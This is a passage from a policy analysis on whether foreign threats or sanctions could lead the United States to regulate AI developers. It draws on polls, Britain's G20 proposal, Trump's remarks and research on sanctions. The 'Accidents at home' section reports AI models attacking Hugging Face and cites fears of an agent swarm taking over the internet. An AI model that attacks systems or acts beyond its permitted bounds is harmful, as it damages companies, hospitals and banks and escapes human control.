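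China can also treat its technology companies severely for its own reasons. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, days before it was due, and five months later they fined its affiliate Alibaba the equivalent of $2.8 billion. Both actions followed a domestic dispute about financial risk and monopoly power. Together with the Nexperia case, they suggest that Beijing might restrain a developer that embarrassed it but resist doing so on foreign orders, though no foreign government has tested this over an AI crossing.

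### Voters

Most Americans already think AI is developing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64 per cent held this view, as did 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

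Other polls found similar results. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63 per cent thought progress was too fast in February. When a Fox News poll asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, eight in ten chose careful development. YouGov (2026) found in May and June that 66 per cent of Republicans were worried about the pace, compared with 54 per cent in the AP-NORC poll in September. Republicans may have followed the president's more dismissive tone over the summer, or the polls may differ because of their questions and samples.

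These figures do not yet amount to strong pressure on politicians. Voters disagreed about who should regulate AI. In the Fox News poll, 28 per cent chose the industry itself, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job, so the opposition stood to gain little. None of these polls reported whether Americans would want their government to restrain a developer because a foreign country demanded it.

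### Accidents at home

An AI system that causes harm abroad may also cause it at home. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company headquartered in New York. Amodei cited that attack when he called for a slower pace. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would harm hospitals and banks in the United States as well as in other countries.

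A home state may still do too little if it counts only its own losses. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if damage fell on countries in proportion to their economies, about three-quarters of it would fall abroad. A foreign threat could make American leaders take those foreign losses into account. The threat might add little after an accident that had already hurt many Americans, because the government would already have strong reasons to act.

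### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Allies can press a home state without threatening it. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes them roughly as follows:

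- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third guardrails would have helped with the Medicare breach, which officials learned about only when OpenAI told them. But the announcement mentions no penalty for a state whose developers ignore the compact. It relies on agreement and assistance, including an offer to share the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute with other countries.

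Burnham also went directly to the companies, as Australia did. Before making the announcement, he spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which is based in London, and he asked developers to be transparent. Britain would put international agreement ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). This could weaken Britain's case, because other governments may ask why they should accept rules that it has not yet imposed at home.

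Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so either could block it. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. If Washington signed, American officials who wanted stricter rules could cite their own government's promise, which would be easier to defend than a foreign demand.

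### President Trump's statements, September to November 2026

Trump's remarks on AI varied widely within ten weeks. On 13 September, in Ireland, he said that "negative forces" were raising dangers that would not happen, and that "whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). He acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no details. ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) adds that he thought winning would itself help with the risks. The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

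Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on 24 September, before a summit with President Xi Jinping, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. On 29 September he signed the voluntary accord with six companies. In an interview broadcast on 8 November, he said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working on them with Democrats. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" and would not allow it, though he also said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

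A leader who has called a danger a hoax can evidently say something milder two months later. Domestic politics may explain the change. In the Global Times' *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University points out that the interview came after the midterm elections, when Americans were opposing data centres and calling for stronger AI rules. The leader's words do not show that foreign pressure caused the change, because no government is known to have threatened the United States over AI safety in those weeks. Xiao also questions whether federal measures will follow.

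The statements are not a good guide to policy either. The administration suspended Anthropic's models in June, three months before Trump said AI needed no guardrail except himself. A foreign government that relied on his speeches would have misjudged what his officials were willing to do.

The audience may also have mattered. He made the mildest statement to American television viewers and one of the toughest to foreign leaders. Two speeches are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that a president finds it easier to accept limits on AI when nobody can say that foreigners imposed them.

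### When do sanctions change a government's policy?

Sanctions fail more often than they succeed. In the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged that about a third of the cases since the First World War had succeeded at least partly, rising to about half when the aim was a modest change of policy. In 1997, the political scientist Robert Pape had re-examined 40 successes from an earlier edition and accepted only five, because in most of the others he thought force had decided the matter or the target had not really conceded. A demand that developers log what their agents do looks like a modest change, unlike a demand to stop frontier research.

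Threats may work better than these figures indicate. Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, found in 2003 that many of the economic disputes he studied ended before anyone imposed sanctions, and that targets conceded more in those disputes than in ones where sanctions were imposed. His earlier work found that allies concede more readily than rivals, because rivals expect future conflict and fear that conceding now will weaken them later. The US government would therefore be more likely to accept an AI demand from Japan or Germany than the same demand from China.

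Sanctions seem to rally the public around its government in some cases but not others. In 2015 the European Union decided to require origin labels on goods from Israeli settlements in the West Bank. Guy Grossman, Devorah Manekin and Yotam Margalit found that the decision increased Israelis' support for hardline policies and their hostility towards Europe. In a survey experiment, Israelis were likely to favour concessions only if a key ally imposed a complete boycott. In experiments in Russia, by contrast, Timothy Frye found little sign that information about Western sanctions increased people's support for their government.

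Evidence from the United States is mixed. Emily Blanchard, Chad Bown and Davin Chor found that Republican candidates lost support in the counties most exposed to the foreign tariffs that followed the American tariffs of 2018, and that the party may have lost five House seats because of the trade war. Many voters therefore did not rally around the government. But the administration kept most of its tariffs, so the lost support did not produce the policy that the foreign governments wanted.

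### How a threat could strengthen domestic regulators

Foreign pressure works best when people inside the country already want what foreigners demand. Leonard Schoppa examined why some American trade demands on Japan succeeded around 1990. Japan agreed to spend more on public works and to loosen a law that let small shopkeepers delay the opening of large stores. Japanese consumers and retail chains also wanted more large stores, and the American demand brought their interests into a negotiation that bureaucrats and shopkeepers had dominated. Demands to break up the close ties within business groups had little support in Japan and achieved much less.

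American regulators would start with similar advantages. Most voters already want slower development and human control, and three serious bills are before Congress, so lawmakers would have proposals ready when a threat arrived. Opponents of regulation warn about lost growth, but with sanctions pending, exporters would lose money if Congress did nothing. Farmers, aircraft makers and banks could then lobby against the developers, much as banks in countries at risk of grey-listing lobby for financial rules.

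Some developers might even welcome the rules. A company that wants to slow down worries that its competitors won't, and a government order covering all of them would remove that worry about domestic competitors. If the same coalition threatened China, that would also provide some of the international coordination that Altman requested.

### How a threat could discredit them

A threat could also turn a popular domestic policy into a foreign demand. Trump has already said that only China is happy about the "conspiracy" against AI. If China, or a coalition including it, threatened sanctions unless Congress passed a particular bill, the bill's opponents would have their best argument yet. Its supporters would have to explain why they agreed with a foreign government, and officials who shared safety information with foreigners might be accused of disloyalty.

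Popular support for regulation might not survive that change. People who tell a pollster they want human control of AI have not agreed to accept it on another country's terms. Republicans would probably turn against regulation first, since they worry less about the pace of AI and care more about competing with China. The Israeli study also suggests that a mild penalty could produce anger without concessions.

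Regulators would find it even harder to act if Washington retaliated. Once it had imposed tariffs to defend an American developer, fining that developer would look like giving in to the threat. Officials might postpone even an investigation they had already planned before the threat was made. Lebanon's government similarly found it harder to act against Hezbollah while Israel was bombing the country.

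The backlash is more likely if a rival makes the threat in public and demands something no American politician has proposed. Close allies would have a better chance, especially if they acted after an accident with American victims and asked for a measure already before Congress, such as government evaluators inside the companies. If they made the threat privately, the president could present the new rules as his own idea. But the senators and officials who supported those rules could not then cite the threatened sanctions in public, and exporters would not know they had a reason to lobby.
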